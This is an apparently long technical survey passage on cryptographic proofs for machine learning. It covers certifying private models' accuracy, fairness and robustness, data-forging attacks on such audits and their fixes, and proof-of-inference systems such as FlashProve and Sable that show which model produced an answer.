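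This proof would still verify if a slightly altered copy of the listed scan remained in the dataset. Retraining from scratch removes the listed scan's influence, but a large company could hardly afford to retrain for every request. Faster procedures adjust the existing weights, but proving that such a procedure ran correctly does not prove that it removed all of the influence. The company could also keep using the old model, unless the clinics require each answer to come with a proof that the new model produced it.

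### Bad data, public recipes and discarded runs

A proof of training does not make up for bad data, but the company can combine it with other proofs about the same committed dataset. *ZKBoost* suggests proving that all the records came from approved sources, or that certain copyrighted works were absent. Each check depends on someone having drawn up the right list of sources or works.

Because Train is a public program, the proof usually reveals the architecture and the training recipe, which some developers guard as closely as their data. *ZKBoost* adds dummy nodes to hide the shape of each tree, but publishes the number of trees, their maximum depth and the learning rate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the recipe secret and proving selected facts about it, such as the total amount of computation. This would give clinics weaker assurance, because a hidden recipe could include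 a step they would have objected to.

The company may also train many models and show only one. Suppose it trains 20 models that are all 90% accurate and tests each on 400 scans. If their errors are independent, luck alone will make the best one look about 2.8 percentage points better than it is, and all 20 could have valid proofs. A public record of seed requests would expose repeated official runs, but not rehearsals in which the company tries out datasets and recipes with its own seeds and then registers only the combination it likes best. The new seed would remove the benefit of a lucky draw, but not an advantage the company had built into the data or the recipe.

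## Certifying a private model's accuracy, fairness and robustness

A clinic with a valid proof of training still doesn't know whether the tumour detector works. Certification tests this directly by having an auditor check the hidden model for a stated property. The clinics later check that their answers come from the model that passed. The cycle has four steps.

1. The company commits to its weights, and also to its training data if the property depends on them.
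2. The company proves to the auditor that the committed model has the property on a set of test data.
3. The auditor signs the commitment, which then serves as the certificate.
4. Whoever runs the model attaches a proof of inference to each answer, showing that the certified weights produced it.

Luck and colleagues write the second step as one relation that covers most published schemes. The public part contains the commitments and the test data *S*. The witness contains the model *h*, the training data *D* and the random strings behind the commitments. The relation holds when the commitments match and *f*(*h*, *D*, *S*) = 1, where *f* is a public program that tests the property. Designers can certify another property by changing *f*.

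### Accuracy and group fairness

For accuracy, *f* counts the model's mistakes. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 labelled scans and the company claims an error rate of at most 5%. The company proves the model's prediction for each scan, records a 1 for each prediction that differs from the label, and proves that the total is at most 50. The auditor does not learn which scans the model got wrong, or exactly how many. The computation grows with the number of scans.

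Group fairness compares how a model treats different groups. Under the simplest definition, demographic parity, each group should receive favourable decisions at about the same rate. If a bank's model approves 300 of 500 men and 220 of 400 women, the rates are 60% and 55%, a gap of 5 percentage points. To prove that the gap is at most 8 points without dividing, the bank can multiply both sides by the group sizes and show that

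|300 × 400 − 220 × 500| = 10,000 ≤ 0.08 × 500 × 400 = 16,000.

Demographic parity suits loans better than diagnoses, because some diseases are more common in one sex. Another definition, equalized odds, compares only people with the same true outcome, such as borrowers who repaid. It therefore needs test data that records the outcomes.

*Confidential-PROFITT* (2022), by Shamsabadi and colleagues, certifies the group fairness of decision trees and random forests. The company trains them with an algorithm that limits unfairness, then proves facts about the paths its committed training records take through the trees. *OATH* (2024), by Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, puts the time this takes at about half a millisecond per customer query when spread over many queries, excluding the proof of inference that each answer still needs. The certificate covers fairness only on the training records,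 which the company chose.

### Individual fairness and small changes to the input

A model can treat two groups equally on average and still treat one applicant unfairly. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar decisions, whatever their sex or race. FairProof (2024), by Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, gives each applicant a certificate with a proven lower bound on how fair the model is around that applicant's data.

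FairProof works with networks whose neurons apply ReLU, the function max(0, *z*), so each neuron is either off or on. It enumerates the patterns of off and on neurons. Ten neurons can have 1,024 patterns, and 3,000 can have more than 10⁹⁰⁰. FairProof reports times only for networks with up to 130 weights. According to Franzese and colleagues, an applicant would wait about four minutes for a certificate from the largest of these networks, after 80 seconds of work that the bank could do offline.

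*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) avoids the enumeration with PANDA, a system that proves local robustness, meaning that for a given input *x*₀ and limit ε, every input whose entries differ from those of *x*₀ by at most ε receives the same prediction. For a scan, this could mean that changing the brightness of any pixels by up to 1% cannot turn a prediction of "malignant" into "benign".

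Nobody can test every altered scan, so PANDA relies on CROWN, an existing method that bounds all of them at once. CROWN encloses each neuron's function between two straight lines. If a ReLU neuron's input can range from −1 to 3, for example, its output is never above the line 0.75(*z* + 1) and never below zero. Weighted sums of straight lines are still straight lines, so CROWN can carry these bounds through the whole network. Suppose it finds that

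benign score − malignant score ≤ 0.2*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ − 0.1,

where the two pixels have values *x*₁ = 0.3 and *x*₂ = 0.4, and each can change by 0.1. The right side is largest when *x*₁ is 0.4 and *x*₂ is 0.3, which gives −0.17. The benign score therefore always stays below the malignant one.

PANDA leaves the search for good lines out of the proof. The company runs CROWN as usual, commits to the lines it finds, and proves only that they are valid. For the upper line of a ReLU neuron, checking the two ends of the range is enough, because ReLU never curves downwards. For S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, the proof also checks the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

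| Test network | Neuron function | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income data, 130 weights (from FairProof) | ReLU | 35 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB |
| Medical queries, 2 layers | ReLU | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Handwritten digits, 3 layers | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers, 2.9 million weights | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| The same | Sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
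| The same | Tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

Each proof covers one input and was generated on one processor core. On the income network, PANDA took about half as long as FairProof to generate a proof, although FairProof's proofs were smaller and quicker to check. The timed version left out the masking that hides the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect adding it to multiply the proving time by a small constant.

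A PANDA proof applies to the integer model, and the team has not proved that rounding preserves the guarantee for the original model. In experiments, PANDA confirmed every certificate that CROWN had issued. But the team tested only inputs that CROWN had certified, so the experiments could not show whether PANDA issues false certificates. Like CROWN, PANDA can also fail to certify an input that is robust. Azkaban, another system from 2026, uses a different bounding method and rigorously accounts for rounding. Zhong and colleagues report that Azkaban's proofs are much larger than PANDA's and take longer to produce.

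### Explanations and confidence scores

ExpProof, the system for a bank that must explain its loan decisions, proves that the bank calculated an explanation correctly from its committed model. It uses versions of LIME, a popular method that makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The largest weights show which details mattered most to the model for applications similar to the original. Because the method and the model are fixed, the bank cannot adjust the explanation for a particular applicant. The proof does not show that LIME's explanation describes the model well.

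A company can also discriminate through its model's confidence scores. Many services refer a case to a person when the model is unsure, so a bank could make its model appear unsure about applicants from one district and leave them waiting. Confidential Guardian (2025), by Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, looks for this by testing calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The bank proves what its model answers on reference data, and the protocol groups the answers by confidence. If the model is 55% confident about 200 applicants but right about 190 of them, its accuracy is 95% and the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that had not been manipulated would rarely be so underconfident. The test works only if the reference data include enough people from that district.

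### Passing an audit with forged data

For most of these properties, the proof covers only the test data. That is enough if the company is honest, but Luck and colleagues assume a company that wants both the certificate and a model that violates the certified property. An insurer, for example, might want a certificate of accuracy for a model that rejects almost every claim. The company also knows at least part of the test data before it commits to a model.

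In the attack, called data forging, the company chooses training data that make the model behave well on the known test examples and differently elsewhere. It then trains the model honestly. The proofs of training and of the model's score would both be valid, because the fraud happens before the computation they cover.

A decision tree passed the audit with over 99% accuracy, then scored under 30% on fresh data. The researchers attacked trees trained on six public datasets about subjects such as employment, credit and crime. For fairness, they produced models with almost no gap between men and women on the audit data but a gap of nearly 100 percentage points on other data. In another test, a model matched the audit data almost perfectly but rejected nearly everyone in a fresh sample.

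Decision trees are easy to attack because they can memorise individual records. The attack also worked on XGBoost models after a small change. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. On employment records, networks built to memorise scored an average of 89% on the audit data and 70% on fresh data over ten runs. That gap is far smaller than the one for trees but still large enough to mislead a customer.

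An auditor might ask the company to prove that its training data resemble the test data. Luck and colleagues compared averages and variances with two standard statistical tests, and neither detected any of the forged datasets. They also proved that an attacker can evade a broad family of tests based on summary statistics. They consider it unlikely that some other test would work, but do not rule it out.

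#### The review of nine published schemes

The team then reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six prove accuracy: one for decision trees, zkCNN for image classifiers, and ezDPS for several older kinds of model. The three papers do not say when the company first sees the test data, but they suggest using public datasets, which the company would already know. An auditor could repair all three schemes by changing the order of the steps.

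The designs of the other three leave them vulnerable. Confidential-PROFITT assumes that the company commits to its real training data. In P2NIA, a fairness audit without cryptographic proofs, the company supplies the test data. Confidential-DPproof, the system for certifying differential privacy, correctly proves that the company added noise, but the company can include the same person's record many times, and the noise is then too weak to protect that person. This last problem has no simple fix, because no test data are involved. The researchers suggest that each person could sign their record with their own key, so that the company could prove it used no key twice, but they have not built such a system.

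FairProof, OATH and a scheme by Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) resisted the attack. FairProof certifies each real applicant's case, OATH examines real queries, and Kang and colleagues make the company commit to the model before the company sees the test. However, none of the three offers a formal guarantee about people outside the data it checks. One reviewer helped design OATH and another helped design both "Confidential" systems, so the reviewers weren't entirely independent.

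### Commit first, then draw the test data

The repair uses the same cryptographic tools in a stricter order.

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws *n* independent examples from the population that the model will serve, and sends them to the company.
3. The company proves that the committed model meets the standard on these examples.

Neither the model nor its training data can then depend on the test examples. Luck and colleagues prove that a bad model passes only if the company breaks the commitment or the proof, or the sample happens to be misleadingly easy. The auditor can make such a sample unlikely by drawing enough examples.

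#### How many examples the auditor needs

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the error rate in a random sample is likely to be from the true rate:

P(|observed error − true error| ≥ δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*δ²).

For a margin δ of 0.05 and 99% confidence, the right side must be at most 0.01. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(2 / 0.01) / (2 × 0.05²) = 5.298 / 0.005 ≈ 1,060.

| Margin δ | Examples for 99% confidence | Examples for 99.9% confidence |
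|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
| 0.02 | 6,623 | 9,502 |
| 0.01 | 26,492 | 38,005 |

The number does not depend on the size of the model or the population. Halving the margin requires four times as many examples.

The auditor also has to choose a pass mark. Suppose the clinics want an error rate of at most 5%. If the auditor set the pass mark at an observed rate of 5%, a model with exactly that true rate would fail about half the time by chance. Luck and colleagues therefore add the margin δ to the target rate. With 1,060 scans, δ is 0.05, so the model passes at an observed rate of up to 10%, and a pass guarantees only that its true rate is at most 15%. With a margin of 0.01, a pass would guarantee a true rate of at most 7%, but the auditor would need 26,492 scans.

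Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, a model that labels every scan healthy will be about 99% accurate. A sample of 1,060 scans will contain only about eleven that show tumours, but the auditor needs 1,060 such scans to measure the model's miss rate for tumours to within five percentage points.

Certifying group fairness requires larger samples because both groups' rates are uncertain. Under Luck and colleagues' bound, estimating each rate to within one percentage point at 99% confidence takes about 30,000 people from each group. Even then, a pass guarantees only that the true gap is within four percentage points of the target.

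The same calculation applies to robustness. An auditor could draw 1,060 fresh inputs and request a PANDA proof for each, to estimate how often the model resists small changes to its input. At 226 seconds per proof, the proofs for the network with 2.9 million weights would take about 67 hours on one processor core, not counting the extra computation needed to hide the weights.

#### Why the auditor cannot reuse a test set

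Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model chosen without knowledge of the sample. The company normally sees the test examples during the audit because it has to run its model on them. If the model fails, the company can fit the next version to those examples. A second test on the same data would then measure how well the new version had memorised the answers.

The auditor could keep the examples hidden by running the audit under multiparty computation, but the results would still leak information about them. A company that learns whether each new version passed can keep the changes that helped on this sample, even if they don't help elsewhere. The danger comes from adapting to the results, not from testing several models. If the company committed to 100 models before the examples were drawn, 1,981 examples would be enough to estimate all 100 error rates to within 0.05 with 99% confidence.

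A company can get a bad model certified by repeating the audit, even if each attempt uses fresh data. If the model has a 1% chance of passing each audit, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. The auditor should therefore publish every attempt or demand more evidence each time.

### Auditing the questions customers really ask

OATH, by Franzese and colleagues, audits a model's group fairness using customers' queries, which provide fresh data whenever the model is used. It requires a model that scores each person and approves those above a threshold. The bank first certifies its model on a calibration set, which it may choose itself. A biased model can pass this stage if the set is badly chosen, but the later audit of real queries should expose it.

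1. An applicant signs a query and sends it to the bank, which returns a signed decision.
2. The applicant sends the auditor a hash of the query, the decision and some random digits. The hash reveals nothing about the application.
3. At audit time, the bank commits to its records of all the queries and proves that the approval rates in them differ by no more than the permitted gap.
4. The auditor picks the same number of records at random from each group. For each one, the bank proves that the certified model made the decision and that the record matches the applicant's hash.

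If a record and a hash disagree, the signatures show whether the bank or the applicant is lying. The applicant never waits for a proof, and the exchange takes about a quarter of a second.

Suppose the bank alters some decisions or records to hide a difference of ε in the gap. If the auditor checks ν records from each group, the bank is caught with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

With 3,800 records from each group, a bank that hides one percentage point has at most about a five-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection. If it hides a quarter of a point, the limit is just under 1%. These figures don't depend on how many queries the bank answered, so the most demanding part of the audit doesn't grow with query volume.

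The auditor samples each group separately because a few changes can have a large effect on a small group. Suppose 20,000 of a million applicants belong to a minority. The bank could shift their approval rate by one percentage point by altering 200 records. A random sample of 7,600 from all applicants would miss every altered record about 22% of the time, but a sample of 3,800 from the minority would almost certainly include some.

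An audit of 7,600 decisions by a logistic regression model took about 83 minutes on a laptop, mostly spent checking the hashes. For ResNet-101, an image classifier with 42.5 million weights, Franzese and colleagues estimate that an audit would take about 9.7 seconds per query, averaged over a million queries. The total would be 112 days on one machine, compared with 17 years for proving every answer.

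OATH detects unfairness only after people have received their decisions. It also assumes that neither the bank nor the auditor can invent applicants, because the bank could otherwise hide unequal approval rates by approving fictitious women. Demographic parity suits this kind of audit because measuring it requires only the decisions and each applicant's group. Accuracy is harder to audit from live queries because a clinic, for example, may not know for months whether a diagnosis was right.

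### Commit-then-challenge for language models

The zkLLMPoT system, by Liang and colleagues, applies the stricter order to language models. It proves the result of a test, not how the company trained the model, although its name refers to proofs of training. The computation needed for the proof therefore doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

The auditor first chooses a measure and an acceptable range for its value. The company fixes the program that calculates the measure and commits to its model's weights. The auditor then reveals the test texts, and the company proves the value its model achieves on them. The default measure is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the real next token a higher probability. The auditor can also compare the loss on texts about two groups of people, look for a suspiciously low loss on a text that the company denies training on, or score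 the model's answers to dangerous requests.

| Model | Weights | Committing to the weights (once) | Proving one 512-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | 138 s | 53 s |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 175 s | 59 s |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 171 s | 41 s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 206 s | 42 s |

For a model with 13 billion weights, proving takes 131 seconds. Checking a proof takes under half a second in every case, and the proofs for the four models in the table are 17 to 20 megabytes. Liang and colleagues calculated the times by measuring each type of operation on a graphics processor, using artificial data with the right dimensions, and adding up the results. They estimated some of the times for nonlinear functions from measurements at other sizes. A complete proof of a real model could take longer.

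A single text is also weak evidence about a model. At the same rates, 1,060 texts would take 12 to 17 hours for the four smaller models and about 39 hours for the largest. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to quantities with fixed limits, such as the share of questions answered correctly. The loss has no upper limit, so the auditor would have to cap it or use a different bound.

The auditor must also set the acceptable range. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical papers reduced the loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99. A threshold between those values could separate a specialised model from an ordinary one, but each new task would need its own trial measurements.

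Finding text that a language model hasn't trained on is hard, since these models train on much of the public internet. An auditor could use documents written after the company committed to its model, such as that week's medical reports.

### Paying for fresh data and checking the auditor

Every audit uses up a set of labelled examples. For a tumour detector, the labels may require biopsies or second opinions, and hospitals cannot reuse the scans they sold for training. Each clinic benefits from the certificate whether or not it helped pay for it, so clinics have a reason to let others pay. The company gains most directly and might pay, but an auditor who depends on its fees has a reason to choose easy cases. A hospital that earns a share of the model's income has a similar conflict of interest if it supplies the test scans.

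In the scheme by Kang and colleagues, the customer supplies the test data. The company commits to its model, the customer commits to a test set, and both pay deposits. The customer then reveals the test set. If the company proves that its model reaches the promised accuracy, the customer pays for the service. If the company fails or refuses to do so, it loses its deposit. This could work for a large hospital group that can collect its own test cases, but is unlikely to work for a small clinic.

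A dishonest auditor can do the most damage by showing the company the test data before the company commits. Every commitment and proof would still be valid, and none would reveal that the company had prepared for the test. Franzese and colleagues assume that the parties do not collude, because the law punishes collusion severely. As a stronger safeguard, several hospitals could commit to a large archive of test cases, and a public random draw could select the examples after the company has committed. The auditor could not leak the selection in advance, but an auditor with access to the archive might still leak all of it.

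An auditor could also choose unusually difficult cases to make a company fail the audit, or to help its competitor. If the auditor must publish a commitment to the test set, a second auditor can later inspect the same cases. Liang and colleagues and Luck and colleagues don't address these problems, because they assume that the auditor follows the protocol.

If the company publishes its proof as a file, the auditor cannot approve a model that failed the published test. OATH's proofs convince only the auditor who takes part in the session, so if that auditor lies about the result, a clinic has no proof of its own to check.

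## Proving which model produced an answer

A certificate covers one set of weights, but the host can still use a different set to answer a clinic's questions. *FlashProve-Next* lists substitutes that require less computation: a smaller model, the same model at lower numerical precision, skipped layers, a shortened conversation, less reasoning, or a stored answer to a similar earlier question.

### Substituted models and inflated bills

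Anyone can check whether a service is running the open-weight model it claims to offer by running the genuine weights and comparing the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They sent the same prompts to each service and to their own copy of the weights, then measured how similar the answers were as strings of characters. If both sources run the same model, two answers from different sources should on average be about as similar as two answers from the same source. Eleven of the 31 services failed this test. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations the researchers tried. A failure doesn't show intent to deceive, since a host may have rounded the weights and thought the change too small to mention.

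Hosts that charge by the token can also cheat on the count. Reasoning models generate many tokens before they answer, and many hosts bill for these tokens without showing them. *CoIn* (2025), by Sun, Wang and colleagues, has the host build a hash tree over fingerprints of the hidden tokens. An auditor checks the count against the tree and tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the question. In experiments, the method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts.

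A host can also overcharge for visible text, because the same string can be split into tokens in several ways. If the model wrote "tumour" as one token, the host could report "tum" and "our" and bill for two. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues analyse this trick in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) and recommend charging by the character. Their work and *CoIn* show that overcharging is possible and profitable, but neither measures how often hosts do it.

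### Why comparing outputs misses small substitutions

Suppose a group of clinics knows that the advertised model answers 90% of its test questions correctly and that a cheaper model answers 80%. If the host always uses the cheaper model, the clinics need about 70 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest host. If the host uses the cheaper model for one random query in twenty, the expected score falls to 89.5%, and the clinics need about 22,600 questions for the same chance of detection and risk of false accusation. Halving the share of substituted answers roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

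The host can also recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the real model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues examined this evasion along with quantization and random substitution, and found that detection methods relying on text alone are weak against them. The probabilities the model gave to each token would reveal more, but hosts often withhold them. For a closed model, customers have no genuine copy to compare with. A statistical test measures answers on average, so a clinic cannot use it to determine which model assessed a particular patient.

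### A proof of inference, step by step

A proof of inference settles the question for a single answer.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, and a hash of everything else that determines the answer, such as the lookup tables and rounding scales.
2. The clinic sends its prompt with a fresh random number.
3. The host runs the integer model and returns the answer.
4. The host passes the prompt and answer through the model again, records the intermediate values, and proves each layer.
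5. The clinic's software checks the proof against the published commitment, the prompt it sent and the answer it received.

In *Sable*, a system for open-weight models, Solberg (2026) warns that the clinic must never get the commitment from the host, because a dishonest host could supply the commitment to a cheaper model. Anyone can recompute the commitment from open weights, but for a closed model the clinic needs an auditor to sign it. Without that signature, the proofs show only that the host keeps using the same weights, which might have been the cheaper model's from the start.

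The second pass in step 4 takes less time than writing the answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the ones before it. Once the answer exists, the host can feed in the text all at once and compute the model's scores for the next token at every position. For a 900-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the proof covers one pass over 999 positions, because the host doesn't need to feed in the last token.

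#### Joining the layers

Sable uses sum-check to work back from the output, layer by layer, as GKR does. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, designed for the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-V3. ZK-DeepSeek proves small pieces of each matrix product separately, then merges the proofs in pairs until one is left. The size of this final proof doesn't depend on the size of the model.

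The separate pieces must be linked, or a host could combine correct layers from different queries. Wang compresses each layer's output into one number using a random multiplier *z*. If *z* is 10, the output (3, 1, 4) becomes 3 + 1 × 10 + 4 × 100 = 413, and the next layer's input must also give 413. An altered input of (3, 1, 5) would give 513. In a large field, two different lists almost never produce the same number for a random *z*.

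#### Choosing the token and stopping

The model's last layer produces a score for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest score, and the host proves that no other token scored higher. Most chatbots instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a host that controlled the randomness could steer the answer.

Sable gets its randomness by hashing the clinic's random number, the commitment, the prompt and the settings. Suppose "benign", "malignant" and "unclear" have whole-number weights of 50, 30 and 20, and the hash gives the fraction 0.62. Multiplying by the total of 100 gives 62, which falls in the range for "malignant", 50 to 80, so the next token must be "malignant". The host could still refuse to answer until the clinic sends a random number that suits the host, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

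The statement must also specify where the answer ends. Otherwise, a host could cut an answer short and produce a valid proof for the shortened version, because its remaining tokens would still be correctly chosen. Sable requires the last token to be a stop token unless the answer has reached its maximum length.

Such a proof prevents the false splitting of "tumour" because it covers the tokens the model actually chose. Hidden notes are harder to handle, because in Sable the customer must receive the full sequence, including any instructions the host added, and rejects a proof with a hidden beginning. A service that conceals its model's reasoning would need a proof that keeps those tokens in the witness and shows that their number matches the bill.

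A valid proof does not show when the host did the computation. The host could draft an answer with a model that needs less computation and run the real one only for the proof. *FlashProve-Next* points out that this saves no work, because the proof needs the full computation, and the proof succeeds only if the answer is one the real model would have given.

### Earlier systems

The first general tools, such as ZKML (2024), translated a network into equations for a general-purpose proof system. zkLLM (2024) used sum-check for the matrix products, lookups for other functions, and a special protocol for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, it took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of Llama-2-13B and then 803 seconds to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens. zkGPT (2025) proved the much smaller GPT-2, with 124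 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. The same paper reports that zkLLM took 15.8 seconds for GPT-2.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead of succinct proofs at a thousand or more times the original computation. Speeds rose quickly during 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. It compares this with the 53 tokens per second that the start-up Attestable announced in August 2026 for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 GPU. Attestable's system rounds the matrix products to integers and handles up to 16,000 tokens.

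### FlashProve

In November 2026, researchers from Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that hides the weights. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, over 5,000 times as fast, though the two tests may have used different hardware.

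#### Proving only the active experts

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain subnetworks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. As a result, only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are active for each token. The prover's work grows with the number of active weights, not the total (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

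This shortcut is safe only if the statement being proved includes the router's choice. If the router gives four experts scores of 2.1, 0.4, 3.7 and 1.2 and the model uses the highest-scoring one, the host must prove that the third expert has the highest score, and then needs to prove only that expert's matrix products. Without the first proof, the host could use any expert it liked. The commitment still covers all the experts, so the host cannot replace an idle one.

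FlashProve streams the weights from the computer's main memory one layer at a time, so it can run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, though it also needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory. It can prove requests in batches after the model has answered them. It proves a single request at 17 tokens per second and a batch of 24 at a combined 111 tokens per second. A clinic would wait about one minute for a single proof, or nearly four minutes for one made in a batch, which uses less processor time per proof.

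#### Size, checking time and cost

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and does not require a graphics processor or access to the weights. The host commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes, and each customer downloads 6.5 megabytes of commitment data.

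One commitment serves at most about 16 million requests, because proofs of this kind open parts of the encoded weights, and the random values that hide the rest protect only a fixed number of openings. A service that proved a million requests a day would need a new commitment about every 16 days, which is a small burden.

Proving which model produced an answer takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model in vLLM, a standard serving program, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. A host with eight H100s would need roughly 580 to 750 more H100s to prove answers as fast as it produced them. But one proof takes only about nine seconds of H100 time in a full batch, which costs less than a cent at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

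FlashProve relies on hash functions for its security, and Anthropic says this makes it resistant to quantum computers. It also avoids the secret starting parameters that some proof systems need.

#### What one proof covers

The 110 tokens per second are tokens that the model reads, and most of them may belong to the prompt. Solberg explains that, under FlashProve's default policy, each proof checks a single new token, the greedy choice after the 1,024-token window. The host would need 100 proofs to prove a 100-token answer this way. At the batch rate, they would take about 15 minutes of H100 time and fill 1.9 gigabytes.

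FlashProve has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each token to be the greedy choice. This standard accepts small differences in arithmetic, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest host to substitute a similar model. Neither policy checks random sampling, and a reply that the host cut short is accepted as a complete, shorter reply.

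FlashProve proves the computation of an integer version of Maverick, derived from a release with 4-bit weights. Its arithmetic differs from the 16-bit model's, which can change the answer. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the two models ranked different tokens as most likely at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. At the lower rate, if the disagreements were independent, an honest host serving the 16-bit model would produce the same 100-token answer as the integer model less than once in a thousand attempts.

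The limit of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of English, also rules out most medical records and long conversations. Raising it would increase the computation more than proportionally, because the work in attention grows with the square of the text's length.

#### The machine-checked security proof

Proof systems are easy to get subtly wrong, and Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build this one. The researchers therefore stated the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

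The release includes two verifiers. One is written in Lean and runs slowly, but the Lean proof establishes that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ version is right, but tests could miss an error that only a carefully forged proof would trigger.

Anthropic also warns that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and does not promise that they match. Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to read those definitions and decide whether they describe Llama 4 Maverick. If a definition left out a normalisation step, for example, the theorem could be valid but apply to the wrong network. The release includes an interactive tool to help people read the Lean statements.

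The prover is not formally verified. An error in it cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement, because soundness holds against any prover. But if the prover generated its masking values badly, the weights might slowly leak even while every proof verified. A developer with a valuable closed model therefore has more reason than its customers to audit the prover's code. Constantin reports that Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress".

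### Sable

Sable, also from November 2026, takes the opposite approach to the mismatch. Solberg defines an integer model in which the inputs determine every rounding, softmax value and sampling decision, and expects the host to serve exactly that model. The proof is then bit-exact and covers the whole reply, with no tolerance for a cheat to exploit. Sable handles contexts of up to 16,384 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory.

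| System and model | Tokens | Processor | Proving time | Picoseconds per active weight and token | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | No |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 0.75 | No |
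| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.27 | No |

The fifth column gives only a rough comparison because the processors and the statements proved differ. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses about a tenth of its weights for each token, yet its proof takes almost as long as the dense model's. Sable's prover still has to process the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights, and using fewer experts per token doesn't reduce the attention computation.

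For Qwen2.5-32B, generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens in Sable's own integer software, and about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit floating-point version in SGLang, another standard serving program. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices, is 141 megabytes, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

#### Lookups that cancel out

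Sable works modulo a prime *p* of about 2.1 billion, which keeps the arithmetic fast but can let forged values pass the lookup method described earlier. If the forbidden value 4 appears once, it leaves the unmatched term 1/(*X* − 4), but if it appears *p* times, the terms add up to *p*/(*X* − 4), which is zero modulo *p*, so the check misses the forgery. Smaller computations never make that many lookups, but a 4,096-token proof in Sable makes about 108 billion. Solberg therefore splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰, about half of *p*, and checks each group separately.

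#### What exactness costs in accuracy

Customers of a Sable host would get a slightly worse model. On Wikipedia text, the integer model chose the same greedy token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Ordinary 8-bit versions of the model raised perplexity by only 0.7% to 1.6%. The integer model lost less on tasks, where scores fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

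Solberg traced about a third of the extra perplexity to the 8-bit numbers used in attention. Using 12 bits would remove that third, but the results would no longer fit the proof's lookup table, so a provable version would need an extra rounding step and more lookups. A developer might accept the higher perplexity in return for proofs, but would then need a certificate for the integer model.

#### How the proofs leak the weights

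Sable's commitment encodes each column of weights as a list twice as long, and any half of that list determines the rest. Each proof reveals 612 randomly chosen entries per column, from lists of up to 16.8 million. A customer who kept about 19,000 proofs would hold half of the entries and could calculate every weight. One processor making a proof every 92.5 seconds would produce that many in about 20 days.

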